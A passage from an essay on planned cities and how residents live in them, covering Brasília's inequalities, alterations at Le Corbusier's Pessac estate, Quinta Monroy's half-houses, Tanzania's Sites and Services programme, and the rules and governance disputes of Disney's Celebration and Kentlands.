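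The builders had won the right to stay, but they had to live a long way from the jobs. Holston thinks the government made matters worse by trying to protect the plan. It denied people political rights, suppressed residents' associations and rationed housing by status, all features of the Brazil it hoped to leave behind. People in the Federal District, which contains the capital and its satellites, could not elect their governor until 1990.

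The shape of the superblocks did not cause any of this, since the corporation could have built cheap flats for labourers inside the plan, as Costa had asked. Holston's more basic argument is that the planners wanted a city without Brazil's inequalities but had to build it with Brazil's money, officials and poorest workers. Unless they changed how those workers were paid and housed during construction, the city would have the same inequalities before it opened.

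### Shopkeepers and officials

The people who did get flats coined the word *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis", for the shock of living there. They found the identical façades anonymous, and one resident told Holston that "even the tombstones are standardized". They missed the crowds, the flirting and the chance conversations of other Brazilian cities. They now spent their days going back and forth between home and office.

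Some of Brasília's residents restored older arrangements that the design had replaced. Costa had designed the local shops to face the gardens of the superblocks, with parking and deliveries on the road behind. In several rows, shopkeepers moved their entrances to the road, where the customers were, recreating a small market street. Residents also objected to the glass fronts of their flats. They joked that the lit windows were a television set for the *candango*, the labourer who had built the city and could stand outside and watch a middle-class family have dinner. They put up blinds, pot plants and even birdcages to block the view, and architects later gave new blocks more solid walls.

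Mixing the classes did not go well either. Holston's informants said neighbours with very different habits quarrelled. Many senior officials moved across the artificial lake and built large houses, often with showy façades in historical styles. They joined private clubs on the shore instead of the planned superblock clubs, many of which never opened.

Shopkeepers could move their doors fairly cheaply, and senior officials could afford houses, but nobody could bring back street corners or shorten the distance to the ministries. Those parts of the plan continued to shape residents' daily lives.

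### Did the nation follow?

Brazil spent between 2 and 3 per cent of its national output on the city from 1957 to mid-1962, according to a United Nations estimate that Holston cites. The population density of the central plateau rose from less than one person per square kilometre to about four by the 1980s. The increase was real but modest for a project meant to develop the whole country, and new roads would have caused some of it even if the ministries had been elsewhere.

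As a social model, Brasília did worse. By 1980 almost three-quarters of the Federal District's people lived in satellite towns. Average household income in the Plano Piloto was three and a half times that in the satellites, and income in the lake suburbs was five times that in the satellites. Rich centres and poor outskirts were common in Brazil, but Holston found the contrast sharper in Brasília than elsewhere, partly because top officials also received free houses, cars and servants.

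Poor people still had reasons to prefer Brasília. Holston compared Ceilândia, then the poorest satellite town, with the poorest outskirts of São Paulo in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

| Share with the service | Ceilândia | São Paulo's poorest outskirts |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with sewers | 60% | 19% |
| Homes with telephones | 11% | 5% |
| Homes with rubbish collection | 100% | 80% |
| Streets with lighting | 74% | 25% |

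A family in Ceilândia was much worse off than one in a superblock, but probably better off than it would have been in São Paulo. Critics of Brasília tend to compare Ceilândia with the superblocks, which is the better test of whether the planners kept their promise. The city's defenders tend to compare it with São Paulo, which is the better test of whether Brasília harmed the poor.

Modernist taste did spread. In *Generative copies*, Holston describes working-class and middle-class families across Brazil who built their own houses with the columns, canopies and sunshades of modernist architecture. Professional architects dismissed these houses as kitsch, but he thinks the owners used the style to show that they too were modern. Brasília was not the only cause, because the government had been putting up modernist buildings since the 1930s, and television and magazines made them popular. The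 families also copied the look of the capital without its shared gardens or equal flats.

### The core and the district in 2024

The Federal District's government ran a large household survey in 2024. *PDAD Ampliada* (2025), a summary by the district's statistics institute, IPE-DF, puts the district's population at 2,982,658. The planners designed the Plano Piloto for 500,000 people, but Correio Braziliense's *Mais mulheres chefiam os lares* (2025) gives it 211,600, about 7 per cent of the district's population and fewer than either of the satellite towns of Ceilândia and Samambaia.

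The table compares the Plano Piloto with Lago Sul, the richest of the lake suburbs, and with the district as a whole. The income figures come from França (2026), *Renda média no DF é de R$ 3,1 mil por pessoa*; the work figures from Correio da Manhã (2025), *Setor público não é mais a principal atividade*; and the race figures from França (2025), *População do DF é jovem e de cor parda*.

| 2024 | Plano Piloto | Lago Sul | Federal District |
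|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income per head | R$10,408 | R$15,780 | R$3,169 (urban areas) |
| Workers with a job in the Plano Piloto | 83.5% | 50.4% | 34.4% |
| Workers in the public sector | 35.9% | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| Residents who describe themselves as white | 60.8% | 76.8% | 40% |

By these figures, the Plano Piloto has about 7 per cent of the people and nearly a quarter of the income. SCIA/Estrutural, a settlement that grew up beside the city's rubbish dump, is at the other end of the scale, with an income of R$816 a month per person. Income per person in Lago Sul is 19 times as high.

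The share of the district's workers with jobs in the Plano Piloto fell by six percentage points in three years, to 40.7 per cent in 2021. But Cabello, Viana and colleagues (2026) find in *Cenários populacionais para o Distrito Federal* that the better-paid jobs are still concentrated in the centre while households move further out. The central area lost population between 2010 and 2022. The whole district had a net migration loss of about 91,000 people from 2017 to 2022, and most of those who left moved to cheaper towns just across the border in the state of Goiás. Many of them still commute to the centre.

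The district is also the most unequal part of Brazil by income. The usual measure is the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. *As marcas da desigualdade* (Correio Braziliense, 2025) gives the district 0.547 in 2024, against 0.504 for the country. *DF registra maior desigualdade de renda do país em 2025* (França, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 0.570 in 2025, the district's highest on record. The gap has widened mainly because incomes at the top have grown faster. Extreme poverty did not cause the rise, since the share of people living on less than a quarter of the minimum wage fell from 6.3 per cent in 2012 to 4.7 per cent in 2024. A government that pays its senior staff well would produce much the same gap in a city of any shape.

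### The case for Brasília

Costa changed his mind about some of this. On a visit to the central bus station in the 1980s, he found that people from the satellite towns had taken over a place he had imagined as refined and cosmopolitan. He said they were right and he had been wrong, and that the reality was finer than his dream. In a 1987 review of his plan, he admitted that poorer people had almost no place left in the city, the opposite of what he had intended. He proposed cheaper blocks of flats along the roads to the satellite towns.

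Costa was happier with the superblocks. Beisl Ramos (2011) describes in *Habitar o Plano Piloto* how he recalled Diamantina, a colonial hill town he had seen in the 1920s, and said he wanted to give the residential areas the same calm. This was a much smaller ambition than ending class distinctions, and he seems to have achieved it. Residents also told Holston that life in the Plano Piloto was tranquil and that things worked. They had no traffic jams, little crime and good services, and after a while most of them valued this more than the street life they had lost.

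Beisl Ramos surveyed 62 residents of the four superblocks that were for many years the city's only complete neighbourhood unit. About 75 per cent were satisfied. They liked having schools, shops and services close by, but many did not use them. They shopped in malls, went to the clubs by the lake and sent their children to school elsewhere, because they wanted to be where their friends were. About 80 per cent kept their dealings with neighbours formal. So people can be content in a superblock while ignoring the communal life its planners intended. Residents of Moscow's Narkomfin building were similar in that they welcomed the communal laundry but ate at home.

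The survey is small, and it covers the best-equipped part of the city. Beisl Ramos had lived in the superblocks for about twenty years, and anyone who hated them could have left before her survey. Holston has better evidence of attachment, because he checked what people did. He traced the people who held the 22 top posts in the Interior Ministry in 1977. After a change of president in 1979, 18 of them lost or left those posts, and 16 of the 18 stayed in Brasília, though they were well placed to find work elsewhere. He got similar results in other ministries, but these officials were the people the city served best.

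The demographer Ana Maria Nogales writes in Correio Braziliense that land in the centre of Brasília costs so much that poor families are practically excluded. These high prices are weaker evidence that the plan works than its defenders might claim, because buyers are also paying for a short journey to the best jobs in the region, and heritage rules limit how much anyone can build. To measure the value of the design itself, economists would have to compare flats of the same size and age, equally close to the ministries, inside and outside the superblocks.

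Holston has also defended the city, or at least the spirit in which Brazilians built it. He titled a 2001 essay *The spirit of Brasília: modernity as experiment and risk*. In *Generative copies* he describes that spirit as a willingness to break with the past and imagine a different future. He had already said in 1989 that he did not doubt the importance of planning or the need for utopias. He objects to total design, which leaves no room for the unexpected. He finds Niemeyer's buildings livelier in central São Paulo, among older buildings with other uses, than in Brasília, where everything around them belongs to the same scheme.

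This is a good argument for trying new kinds of city, but an experiment is only useful if someone can change it when it goes wrong. The workers who built Brasília carried much of the risk and had no say in the design.

### Separating design from income

Brasília's form changed some habits, as people drove more, met fewer strangers and spent more of their free time indoors. Part of this change may be due to money rather than design, since well-paid officials with cars and club memberships might live that way in any city. The city's form did not make the classes equal or bring them to live together, and it served people who lived in the planned city far better than those the government kept out.

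The best time to test whether Brasília's form changed how its people lived was the 1960s, when ministries were moving from Rio at different dates. Nobody seems to have collected the figures needed, but suppose clerks in Rio stopped to chat in the street 20 times a week. A year later, those who have moved to a Brasília superblock do so 6 times, and those on the same pay who are still waiting in Rio do so 19 times. The move has reduced their conversations by about 13 a week. But the clerks who moved also left their friends and relatives behind, as the families who went from Bethnal Green to Debden did. Researchers would therefore need a third group, who moved to Brasília in the same year on the same pay but got houses on ordinary streets. If they chat 14 times a week, leaving Rio accounts for about 5 of the lost conversations and the superblock for the other 8.

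Class mixing would be easier to study, even now. The state sold many of the flats after 1965, but in some sectors employers still allocate them. Researchers could compare the ranks and incomes of residents in the two kinds of superblock, and use old staff lists and deeds to see how each has changed. If clerks and directors still share the allocated blocks while only the well-off can live in the sold ones, then the sales separated the classes, and the same buildings could have housed a much more mixed population. If the directors left both kinds as soon as they could afford to, Costa's cheap flats would have let more poor people live near the centre but would not have kept the rich living beside them.

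## How residents alter what was designed for them

Brasília's shopkeepers ignored the plan when they moved their doors to the road, which made the shops easier for customers to use. Changes like this may mean that the architect got something wrong or left residents something to finish for themselves. The best-known study of this question is about an estate that Le Corbusier designed at Pessac, near Bordeaux, in the 1920s.

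### Le Corbusier's houses at Pessac

Henry Frugès, a sugar refinery owner, wanted 135 houses for his workers and told Le Corbusier to treat the estate as a laboratory. Le Corbusier assembled the houses from standard modules, with flat roofs, long horizontal windows and few fixed interior walls. Some had open spaces under the upper floor. *Lived-In Doubles* (Cantero, 2025) reports that they cost about twice as much as ordinary houses of similar size and had no mains water until 1929. Frugès built only 51, and his workers refused to move in.

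According to Steadman's *Life is always right*, a 1928 law rescued the estate by offering people on low incomes cheap loans to buy homes. The occupiers gradually became owners, so they could do as they liked with their houses. Over the next forty years they put pitched roofs on many of them, walled in terraces and the spaces under the upper floors, and built sheds in the gardens. They also narrowed about half of the wide windows.

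In the late 1960s the architect Philippe Boudon interviewed residents to find out why they had altered their houses. Cantero Vinuesa's *To speak in order to inhabit* describes how his team chose owners and tenants from different types of house, both altered and unaltered. To avoid suggesting answers, the team used no set questions and let people talk about their homes for up to an hour and a half. They taped the interviews and compared what people said with what they had built. They reached only about 40 of the 174 residents, partly because the neighbours lost interest once the interviews became routine.

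Boudon found that the most heavily altered houses were mainly those that already stood out, especially on street corners. He had expected people to alter their houses because they disliked living in standardised ones, in which case the houses in the middle of identical rows should have changed most. He concluded that owners were building on the individual character their houses already had, though corner plots may also have had more room for extensions.

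The kitchens and bathrooms were small and fixed, but the other rooms were fairly large and had no load-bearing walls. Residents had turned garages into bedrooms, kitchens, workshops, offices and wine stores. One owner, who had never heard of Le Corbusier, was very pleased with a new arrangement of rooms that turned out to be the architect's original plan.

*Actor-networks in Le Corbusier's housing project at Pessac* (Yiannoudes, 2015) quotes Boudon's conclusion that residents' alterations were a "positive and not a negative consequence" of the design. Le Corbusier had not foreseen them, but his houses had enough space and few enough fixed walls to make them easy.

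Boudon is convincing about the interiors but less so about the outsides of the houses. He attributed the narrower windows to conservative taste. Steadman reports that a French research centre looked at the estate again in 1970 and found more practical reasons. The flat roofs leaked, and owners could not buy replacements for the specially made windows. Boudon admitted that it was hard to establish why people had made particular changes. Le Corbusier had died shortly before the interviews, and the publicity may have affected what people said about his houses.

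### Strategies, tactics and five ways to respond

The French scholar Michel de Certeau, in *The Practice of Everyday Life* (1980), distinguished between strategies and tactics. People who control a place, such as company managers or city officials, can use strategies. They can plan ahead, make rules and keep what they gain. People who use a place that someone else controls have to rely on tactics, taking whatever opportunities come up. One of his examples is a factory worker who uses the employer's machine and some scrap to make something for his own home. The worker keeps the object, but he does not control the machine, and a stricter foreman could stop him the next day.

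Yiannoudes calls the alterations at Pessac tactics, though he also thinks Le Corbusier's design allowed for them. The word fits de Certeau's sense only loosely, because most of the people who changed the houses had come to own them and could expect to keep what they built. Tenants at Pullman would have had little reason to build a new roof, since their landlord could end the lease on ten days' notice.

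Residents can respond to a design in at least five ways, and they need different things for each.

| Response | Example | What residents usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the building | Owners at Pessac added pitched roofs | Secure tenure, spare money, and either permission or slack enforcement |
| Use a space for something else | Parents and children at Narkomfin took over the gymnasium | Permission or slack enforcement, but little money |
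| Evade a rule | Families in an informal settlement in Iquique, Chile, connected themselves to the electricity supply | Slack enforcement |
| Organise | The same families, facing eviction, asked the government to let them stay | Enough people, and some safety from reprisals |
| Leave | Workers walked away from Fordlândia | Somewhere to go and the means to get there |

The families in Iquique had little money and no secure tenure, and they organised because they were threatened with losing their homes. The workers at Fordlândia presented a list of grievances only after they had rioted. But building an extension takes money, and people with money and secure tenure are often not the ones a design has served worst. Residents of an estate with no alterations may therefore be content, or they may lack the power to change it. At Aspra Spitia, built for an aluminium company in Greece in the 1960s,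 Yiannoudes found that the company's control left residents little room to change anything.

Even owners can lose the right to alter their homes. Local authorities considered demolishing the Pessac estate in the early 1970s, but admirers of Le Corbusier began to restore it instead. The authorities then made strict rules about new alterations and encouraged owners to undo old ones. Most of the estate now looks much as it did in the 1920s, and crowds come to see it every weekend. Cindy Mosson, who has written about the estate's history, senses that residents have retreated indoors, according to Steadman.

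### Leaving decisions to residents

The Dutch architect John Habraken wanted housing designed so that residents could easily alter their homes. In *Supports*, published in Dutch in 1961 and in English in 1972, he proposed splitting a block of flats into two parts. The support would contain everything the residents had to share, such as the structure, stairs and main pipes. Each household would choose the rest, including its inner walls, kitchen and other fittings, and could replace them without disturbing the neighbours.

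Habraken separated a block's shared structure, which he called the support, from the fittings inside each flat according to who should decide about them. A family can move its bedroom wall without affecting anyone else, but removing a column endangers the whole block. The two parts also wear out at different speeds. If the structure lasts 100 years and the fittings last 25, residents will refit their flats three times before the block needs replacing, and they can choose a new layout each time. However, a family that outgrows its share of the support still has to move or reach an agreement with a neighbour.

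John Turner was a British architect who had worked in poor settlements in Peru. In *Freedom to Build* (1972), edited with Robert Fichter, and *Housing by People* (1976), he argued that people are better off if they make the main decisions about their housing, not just those about fittings, even if the result looks worse to an official. A family might do well in a rent-free shack close to work, but in a modern house on the edge of the city it could have too little left for food after paying for the house and the bus.

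In Turner's view, a household that decides what to build is managing its own housing even if it hires a builder, while one that digs foundations to a government plan is only supplying labour. He thought the state should provide what people could not get for themselves, such as land, basic services and affordable materials.

Turner's critics doubted that poor people could do so much with so little help. *Beyond the freedom to build* (Carrasco and O'Brien, 2021) cites the writer Mike Davis on the "illusions of self-help" and mentions officials' fear that residents who are free to build will create new slums.

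### Half a house at Quinta Monroy

Carrasco and O'Brien tested these ideas at Quinta Monroy, a settlement of about 100 families on half a hectare near the centre of Iquique. According to Dezeen's *Elemental's Quinta Monroy housing was the most significant building of 2004* (2025), the families approached the government after the landowner's death left them facing eviction. The government brought in Elemental, an architecture firm led by Alejandro Aravena.

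The government allowed $10,000 per household. O'Brien and Carrasco explain in *Contested incrementalism* that the land cost $2,500 of this because the site was so central. Elemental calculated that the other $7,500 would pay for a finished flat of at most 25 square metres. Families already had about 30 and complained of overcrowding. A bigger flat on cheap land at the edge of the city would have taken them away from their jobs and friends.

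Elemental spent its budget on half of a larger home for each of the 93 households, choosing the half that a family would find hardest to build safely. Each household got 36 square metres and an open space beside it, framed by the neighbouring flats, where it could add about as much again. The residents became owners and moved in by 2005. Elemental's Alejandro Aravena won the Pritzker Prize for architecture in 2016.

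Carrasco and O'Brien visited in 2017, mapped the extensions, collected 18 questionnaires and interviewed ten residents. By then, 92 of the 93 households had extended their homes. The original structure had survived an earthquake in 2014. One woman who had been disappointed to get an unfinished house was now proud of what she had made of it. Others had made money from the extra space. One built a room for her daughter and, when the daughter moved out, gave it a separate staircase and rented it out as a flat.

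But 59 households had built beyond the limits Elemental intended. Most of those on the ground floor had covered more of their back yards than planned, which blocked light and air. In one divided house, a family of four had 28 square metres, or 7 per person, slightly less than the average in the old settlement. Their bedrooms had no windows and little room for more than a bed. Sparks from welding during building work had also caused two fires that affected neighbouring homes.

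Elemental had given residents guidelines, but O'Brien and Carrasco found no enforceable limits on extensions and nobody responsible for overseeing them. About half of the upper flats had rooms jutting out over the courtyards or a downstairs neighbour's yard. Some ground-floor families had built into the courtyards, which Elemental had intended as shared space. Upstairs owners could extend in several directions, and their additions could leave the homes below dark.

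Carrasco and O'Brien found 21 upstairs households that had coordinated extensions with their downstairs neighbours. Other residents built upwards to avoid negotiating, and one owner said she could not even paint the front of her house unless the people upstairs agreed.

Quinta Monroy succeeded in keeping poor families in the middle of a city and giving them homes they could enlarge, but it was less successful at protecting them from their neighbours' enlargements. Nobody has compared these families with similar ones who got finished flats on the outskirts, so it is hard to say how much better or worse off they are overall.

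### Plots and pipes in Tanzania

Better evidence comes from Tanzania's Sites and Services programme, which supplied plots, roads and water mains but left people to build the entire house. Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, studied the 12 neighbourhoods it created on empty land in seven cities in the 1970s and 1980s.

They compared each neighbourhood with land within 500 metres that had also been empty. Fields on either side of a project boundary would probably have developed similarly without the project, so a sharp difference at the boundary is good evidence that the project caused it. They used satellite images of all seven cities and detailed building surveys from three.

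By the 2010s the planned neighbourhoods had better access to roads and piped water. In the surveyed cities, their buildings covered about 50 per cent more ground and were 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, but their roofs were no better. Some of the difference came from who owned the houses. When Michaels and colleagues compared houses in different areas that belonged to the same person, about two-thirds of the gap in quality remained.

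One estimate is that the programme raised land values in Dar es Salaam by at least $75 to $100 per square metre, at a cost of no more than $13. These figures are rough because the surveys that showed how much better the houses were came from three other cities, and the house prices used to value the difference came from a fourth. Still, the estimated gain is so much larger than the cost that the programme could be worthwhile even if the gain is overestimated several times over.

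The government also put roads and water mains into 12 informal settlements where people had already built houses. It spent about as much per square metre there, but did not mark out formal plots. Decades later, the houses in these upgraded areas were no better than houses nearby or in slums that had received nothing, and in some comparisons were worse. The roads and water supply were no better either, probably because they had deteriorated.

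One reason may be that a family with a house has less to gain from building a better one. Suppose a basic house costs $1,000, a good one costs $3,000, and the good one rents for $300 a year more. On an empty plot, the good house costs $2,000 more than the basic one, so the owner earns 15 per cent a year on the extra money. An owner who already has a basic house must knock it down and spend the full $3,000 to get the same $300, a return of 10 per cent. If both could earn 12 per cent elsewhere, only the owner of the empty plot would build the good house. Michaels and colleagues also suggest that roads and pipes last longer where enough owners can afford good houses.

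The upgraded settlements are much harder to judge than the new ones, because they already had people and houses when the programme began and there is no closely matched group to compare them with. They may have started out poorer than the slums the government left alone. Poor results decades later also do not rule out that residents benefited from clean water in the meantime.

Michaels and colleagues measured buildings more than people's lives, and they could not rule out that some of the investment would otherwise have gone to other parts of the same cities. The programme also left out the poorest families, who could not afford to take part. But its simple layout may have prevented problems like some of those at Quinta Monroy, because marked plots show owners and their neighbours where the road begins. In upgraded slums in Dar es Salaam, people had built on land intended for public use.

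### Who pays for the changes

People who admire residents' ingenuity can end up giving architects credit for their mistakes. Families at Pessac who put pitched roofs over leaking flat ones were paying to fix Le Corbusier's work, on top of what they had paid for the house. When asked about the alterations, he replied that "life is always right; it is the architect who is wrong", so he seems to have accepted some of the blame.

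If most residents make the same change, it is probably a repair rather than a free choice. For example, if 45 of the 50 owners on an estate replace their roofs, the original roofs were probably bad. If 12 owners turn the garage into a kitchen, 10 make it a workshop, 9 store wine in it and the rest keep a car there, the garage was probably a good design, because it suited families who wanted different things. Pessac's garages were probably well designed by this rough test, but its windows are harder to judge because about half the owners narrowed them.

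Almost everyone at Quinta Monroy enlarged their flat because, as Elemental acknowledged, the flats were too small to begin with. Elemental estimated that a finished flat would cost about $300 per square metre. At that rate, the 36 square metres each family was supposed to add would have cost $10,800, more than the whole government grant. Families spent less by using light materials and their own labour, but they still had to find the money and time. One man's addition was so flimsy that he used it only for storage.

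This complaint is fair to make about the size of the grant, but less fair to make about the architects, who could not have given the families a complete house in the same place for the money. The architects could have pressed for rules to protect the courtyards and windows. Such rules would have cost far less than finishing the flats. Without them, ground-floor families lost daylight to some of their neighbours' extra rooms.

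## Whether choosing to move in settles the matter: Celebration, Florida

Celebration, a town near Orlando that the Walt Disney Company opened in 1996, had far stricter building rules than Quinta Monroy. Owners needed approval even for their choice of shrubs. Yet about 5,000 people entered a lottery to buy the first 350 homes. A Disney executive answered doubts about the rules by saying, "Everyone is here on a voluntary basis," according to Pollan's *Town-Building Is No Mickey Mouse Operation*, written about 18 months after the first family arrived.

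Spelled out, the executive's argument is roughly this:

1. Buyers read the rules and knew what kind of life they were paying for.
2. They could have lived elsewhere, and they can still leave without losing much.
3. If enough of them come to dislike a rule, they can change it.
4. People who buy and stay on these terms have agreed to the developer's control, so they have no more reason to object than the members of a strict golf club.

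If this is right, the objection that benevolent control makes people dependent doesn't apply to a town of willing buyers. Most of Pullman's tenants rented from their employer, whereas Celebration's buyers owned their houses and mostly worked elsewhere. Robert Stern, one of the town's two master planners, called its controls "liberating" because people could put money into a house without worrying about what the neighbours might do to theirs.

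### New Urbanism and Disney's town

Celebration's planners belonged to New Urbanism, a movement that wanted to replace car-dependent suburbs with places like old small towns. They favoured narrow connected streets, small plots, front porches close to the pavement, garages on back alleys, and shops within walking distance. They rejected nearly all of modernist planning but kept its hope that layout would change how people live. The movement's best-known architects, Andrés Duany and Elizabeth Plater-Zyberk, had designed the Florida resort of Seaside in the 1980s. SAH Archipedia's *Kentlands* describes their next well-known project, a Maryland suburb begun in 1988, as the country's first New Urbanist community that was not a resort.

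Disney had several reasons to build. Walt Disney had wanted a model city of 20,000 people in the 1960s, but the company shelved the idea after he died. In the 1980s its empty land in Florida made the company attractive to corporate raiders, and the county wanted more taxpayers. Disney had paid about $200 an acre for the land and was selling quarter-acre plots at Celebration for $80,000 or more. Before inflation and the cost of roads and drains, that is at least 1,600 times as much per acre, a gain Ebenezer Howard would have kept for the residents.

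A pattern book governed the look of the houses. According to Bunk's *How Disney’s ‘Community of Tomorrow’ Became a Nightmare*, buyers chose from four types of plot and six architectural styles, such as Victorian and French Normandy. The town's rules also required curtains to look white or off-white from the street. Each household could hold one garage sale a year and put up one small political sign in the 45 days before an election.

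Todd Hill, a landscape architect from Atlanta, told Pollan that he had never been much of a volunteer, but after two months in Celebration he felt part of a community and joined the Rotary club. Parents let children of about ten wander to the pool and the shops. But the town had no hardware store or pharmacy, and most working residents commuted half an hour to Orlando.

### The school and the "positive parents"

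Disney had promoted Celebration's public school as a model for the next century. Pollan thought the school was the main reason buyers paid 25 to 40 per cent more than they would have for similar homes nearby. When the school opened in 1996, it put up to six year groups in one room, set few tests and gave written assessments instead of grades. About 30 parents began meeting to press for changes. Disney's executives listened but said they could not tell a public school what to do.

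The critics went to the newspapers, which welcomed a story about trouble in a Disney town. Most residents then rallied to the school, with help from Disney. Brent Herrington, whom Disney paid to manage the town, used his newsletter to raise money for a "positive parents" fund, a name that made the critics sound negative. Disney also put one of the school's leading defenders on its payroll. Several critics said that neighbours shunned them and that Herrington snubbed them, though he denied taking sides. About 30 children, 16 per cent of the total, left the school that year, and the principal and six of the 19 teachers quit.

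The scholar Andrew Ross lived in the town for a year and wrote about it in *The Celebration Chronicles*. A summary on Imaginerding describes Ross as finding "a real place with real problems." The school dispute supports that view. Residents called newspapers to complain about reading lessons, which undercuts critics' frequent comparison of Celebration to *The Stepford Wives*, a story about eerily docile suburban wives.

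### Badly built houses

In *Disney Town*, the journalists Frantz and Collins (2000) describe moving to Celebration in the summer of 1997 and discovering that their neighbours' porch stairs were on their land. The builder took six weeks to move the porch. Another family's house had no sewer connection when they moved in. Some of the smaller houses had two-storey porches resting on plastic columns designed for one storey, and the columns bent.

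Town & Country, one of the two main builders, was months late on dozens of houses. A pastor asked his congregation to pray for "those Town & Country marriages". The firm had expected to build for $62 a square foot but spent $82, an overrun of $40,000 on a 2,000-square-foot house. Disney had hurried the builders, and skilled workers were scarce around Orlando. The pattern book also added time and expense, so the control over appearances that buyers were paying for probably made the workmanship worse.

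In July 1996 Town & Country knocked down a half-built house because its garage would have stuck three feet into the next plot. The crew worked at night under spotlights so that tourists would not see. The family got a new house because the wife worked for Disney and e-mailed senior executives over the weekend, which few other buyers could have done.

Most people Frantz and Collins spoke to still thought the move was worth it, and many said the building problems had brought them together. Some of the friendliness that visitors credited to the porches may therefore have come from shared problems such as leaking roofs, and from everyone being new.

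### The town centre after Disney

In 2004 Disney sold the town centre to Lexin Capital, a private-equity firm. The centre included about 100 individually owned flats, many of them above shops. Goonan (2016) reports in *County issues code violations on Celebration condominium*, a post on a blog critical of residents' associations, that Lexin held a 60 per cent share in the association for these buildings and was responsible for their exteriors. The flat owners said that roofs had leaked since 2006 and that they never had enough votes to force Lexin to repair them.

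By 2016 there was mould, rotten wood and termite damage, and balconies were coming away from the walls. The flat owners' association wanted to charge owners at least $20,000 to $40,000 a flat and, according to PaintSquare, sued Lexin in April that year. The Real Deal's *Mold, decay putting damper on Florida town's Disney magic* (2016) reports that residents wanted $15 million to $20 million in repairs, while Lexin's president put the cost closer to $5 million.

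If the owners of the 104 flats had to pay 40 per cent of the bill, in line with their share of the association, and split it equally, each flat's owner would owe about $19,000 if the total was $5 million and $77,000 if it was $20 million. The bill affected only a small part of the town, though. The National Law Review's *Disney Built Community Faces Serious Construction Deficiencies* counts about 4,000 houses in Celebration, and Lexin did not control them.

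### What buyers agreed to

Buyers could hardly have missed the rules on appearance, since the town's looks were a large part of what Disney was selling. Residents who later objected to the rule on white curtains therefore had a weak complaint.

They knew much less about who would govern them. Herrington and Tom Lewis, an executive closely involved in planning the town, both told Pollan that all power would pass to the homeowners in eight or ten years. But under the covenants every buyer had to sign, the homeowners' association could not change any rule without Disney's written approval for as long as Disney owned a single acre in or beside the town. Lewis thought these terms were standard. Wayne Hyatt, the lawyer who was their main author, acknowledged that they were unusual, but only after Pollan cited specific articles. If one of the town's own planners had misunderstood the covenants,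 most buyers probably had too.

Many of them might not have cared. Most people Pollan met had complete confidence in Disney, and one prospective buyer laughed at the idea that homeowners could run the town better. Brian Haas, a surgeon, reasoned that after so much publicity the company could not let Celebration fail. But Disney was free to sell, and it sold the town centre about seven years later. Agreeing to a company's discretion is much riskier than agreeing to a fixed rule, such as one requiring white curtains, because in ten years a different company may be exercising that discretion.

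### Leaving, and changing the rules

Leaving was fairly easy at first. The sales contract barred owners from profiting on a house they sold within a year unless they proved hardship. Disney offered to waive this rule for families leaving over the school if they promised never to reveal their reasons. One of them, Rich Adams, refused to sign and left anyway, and Disney did nothing to stop him. Herrington later admitted that the secrecy agreement "probably wasn't the best choice".

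Staying to complain was harder, partly because everyone had money invested in the town. Suppose a house sells for $250,000, including a $50,000 premium for the school. If bad publicity halves that premium, each of 350 owners loses $25,000. Neighbours would then be angry with the critics even without Disney's encouragement, and a family that wanted to leave would have a good reason to keep quiet until it had sold. In Hirschman's terms, every use of voice made exit more expensive. For the flat owners of 2016, exit was already expensive because they had to find buyers willing to take on the repair bill. A 91-year-old woman who had recently bought a flat said nobody had told her about the bill.

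Residents had the least power over the rules themselves. Hyatt argued that Disney's veto protected owners by preventing any group of neighbours from suddenly rewriting the terms on which the others had bought. This is a reasonable aim, but requiring a two-thirds vote of the owners would have achieved it without giving Disney a veto.

Developers elsewhere in Florida have kept control by other means. Dinkova (2026) explains in *Hostage to the HOA* that state law requires a developer to hand over control of a residents' association once it has sold most of the planned homes. The developer of Portofino Vista, in St. Cloud, planned 262 houses about two decades ago and has completed 57. Its employees still hold all three seats on the board because it has not sold the 132 houses needed to pass the halfway mark. Dinkova identified five complexes with complaints of this kind, but nobody knows how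 common such complaints are.

The argument from consent therefore justifies the rules that Celebration's buyers could see, but not the power Disney kept over changes to them. It also doesn't cover children as well, because they don't choose where they live. That is true in any town, and Celebration's children had more freedom than most. The school is harder to defend on these grounds, since the children were the ones taking part in the experiment. Parents who disliked it could find another school, but for one mother that meant a 25-mile drive.

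### Do sociable streets make sociable people?

The best-known test of New Urbanism's social claims comes from Kentlands. Kim (2000) compared it in 1999 with "Orchard Village", a pseudonym for a conventional suburb a few miles away. The two were similar in age, and the average house price was $360,000 in Kentlands and $340,000 in Orchard Village. About 750 people answered a survey, some 130 gave long interviews, and about 70 logged their activities for a week.

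Kentlands did better than Orchard Village on all four of Kim's themes: walking, attachment to the place, contact with neighbours and a sense of the suburb's identity. Many Kentlands residents called it home, while people in Orchard Village tended to praise its convenience and good houses. *Physical and Psychological Factors in Sense of Community* (Kim and Kaplan, 2004) reached a similar conclusion and found natural features and open spaces particularly important. A conventional suburb could provide those without porches or alleys. Kentlands also had a school, a church and shops, which Orchard Village lacked, so the comparison can't show how much the street design contributed.

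Many residents of Kentlands said they felt almost forced to talk to their neighbours. When one came home with a new car, two dozen neighbours gathered round to ask about it. People in the flats, however, complained that they felt cut off from the families in houses.

Kim did not test for selection effects. The movement's own organisation, CNU, concedes in *Design promotes social interaction* that sociable people may be choosing these places. It also cites a man who knew roughly six families in his old Memphis neighbourhood and 150 in his new one, but he was the new development's project manager, so his job probably involved meeting residents. Kim's interviews offer slightly better evidence. Some shy people had moved to Kentlands for its looks or convenience, and neighbours described one woman who hated it at first and later helped with block parties. Other shy people never came to any events.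 To settle the question, researchers would need to measure people's social lives before and after they moved, as the study of step-counting app users did for walking.

Selection is a serious problem for the claim that design creates community, but it supports the argument from consent. If sociable people moved to Kentlands and found the company they wanted, the place served them well even if it changed nobody. Buyers also paid about 12 per cent more there than in nearby conventional suburbs, according to Tu and Eppli's (1999) analysis of 2,061 house sales in *Valuing New Urbanism*.

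What residents had paid for could still change. According to Washingtonian's *This Innovative Suburb Once Seemed Like a Failure* (2018), the developer of Kentlands ran short of cash and had to hand control in 1991 to a bank, which brought in ordinary suburban chain stores. Kentlands still kept much of its character, and some residents told Kim how much they enjoyed walking to the shops.

### Utah City and Disney's return

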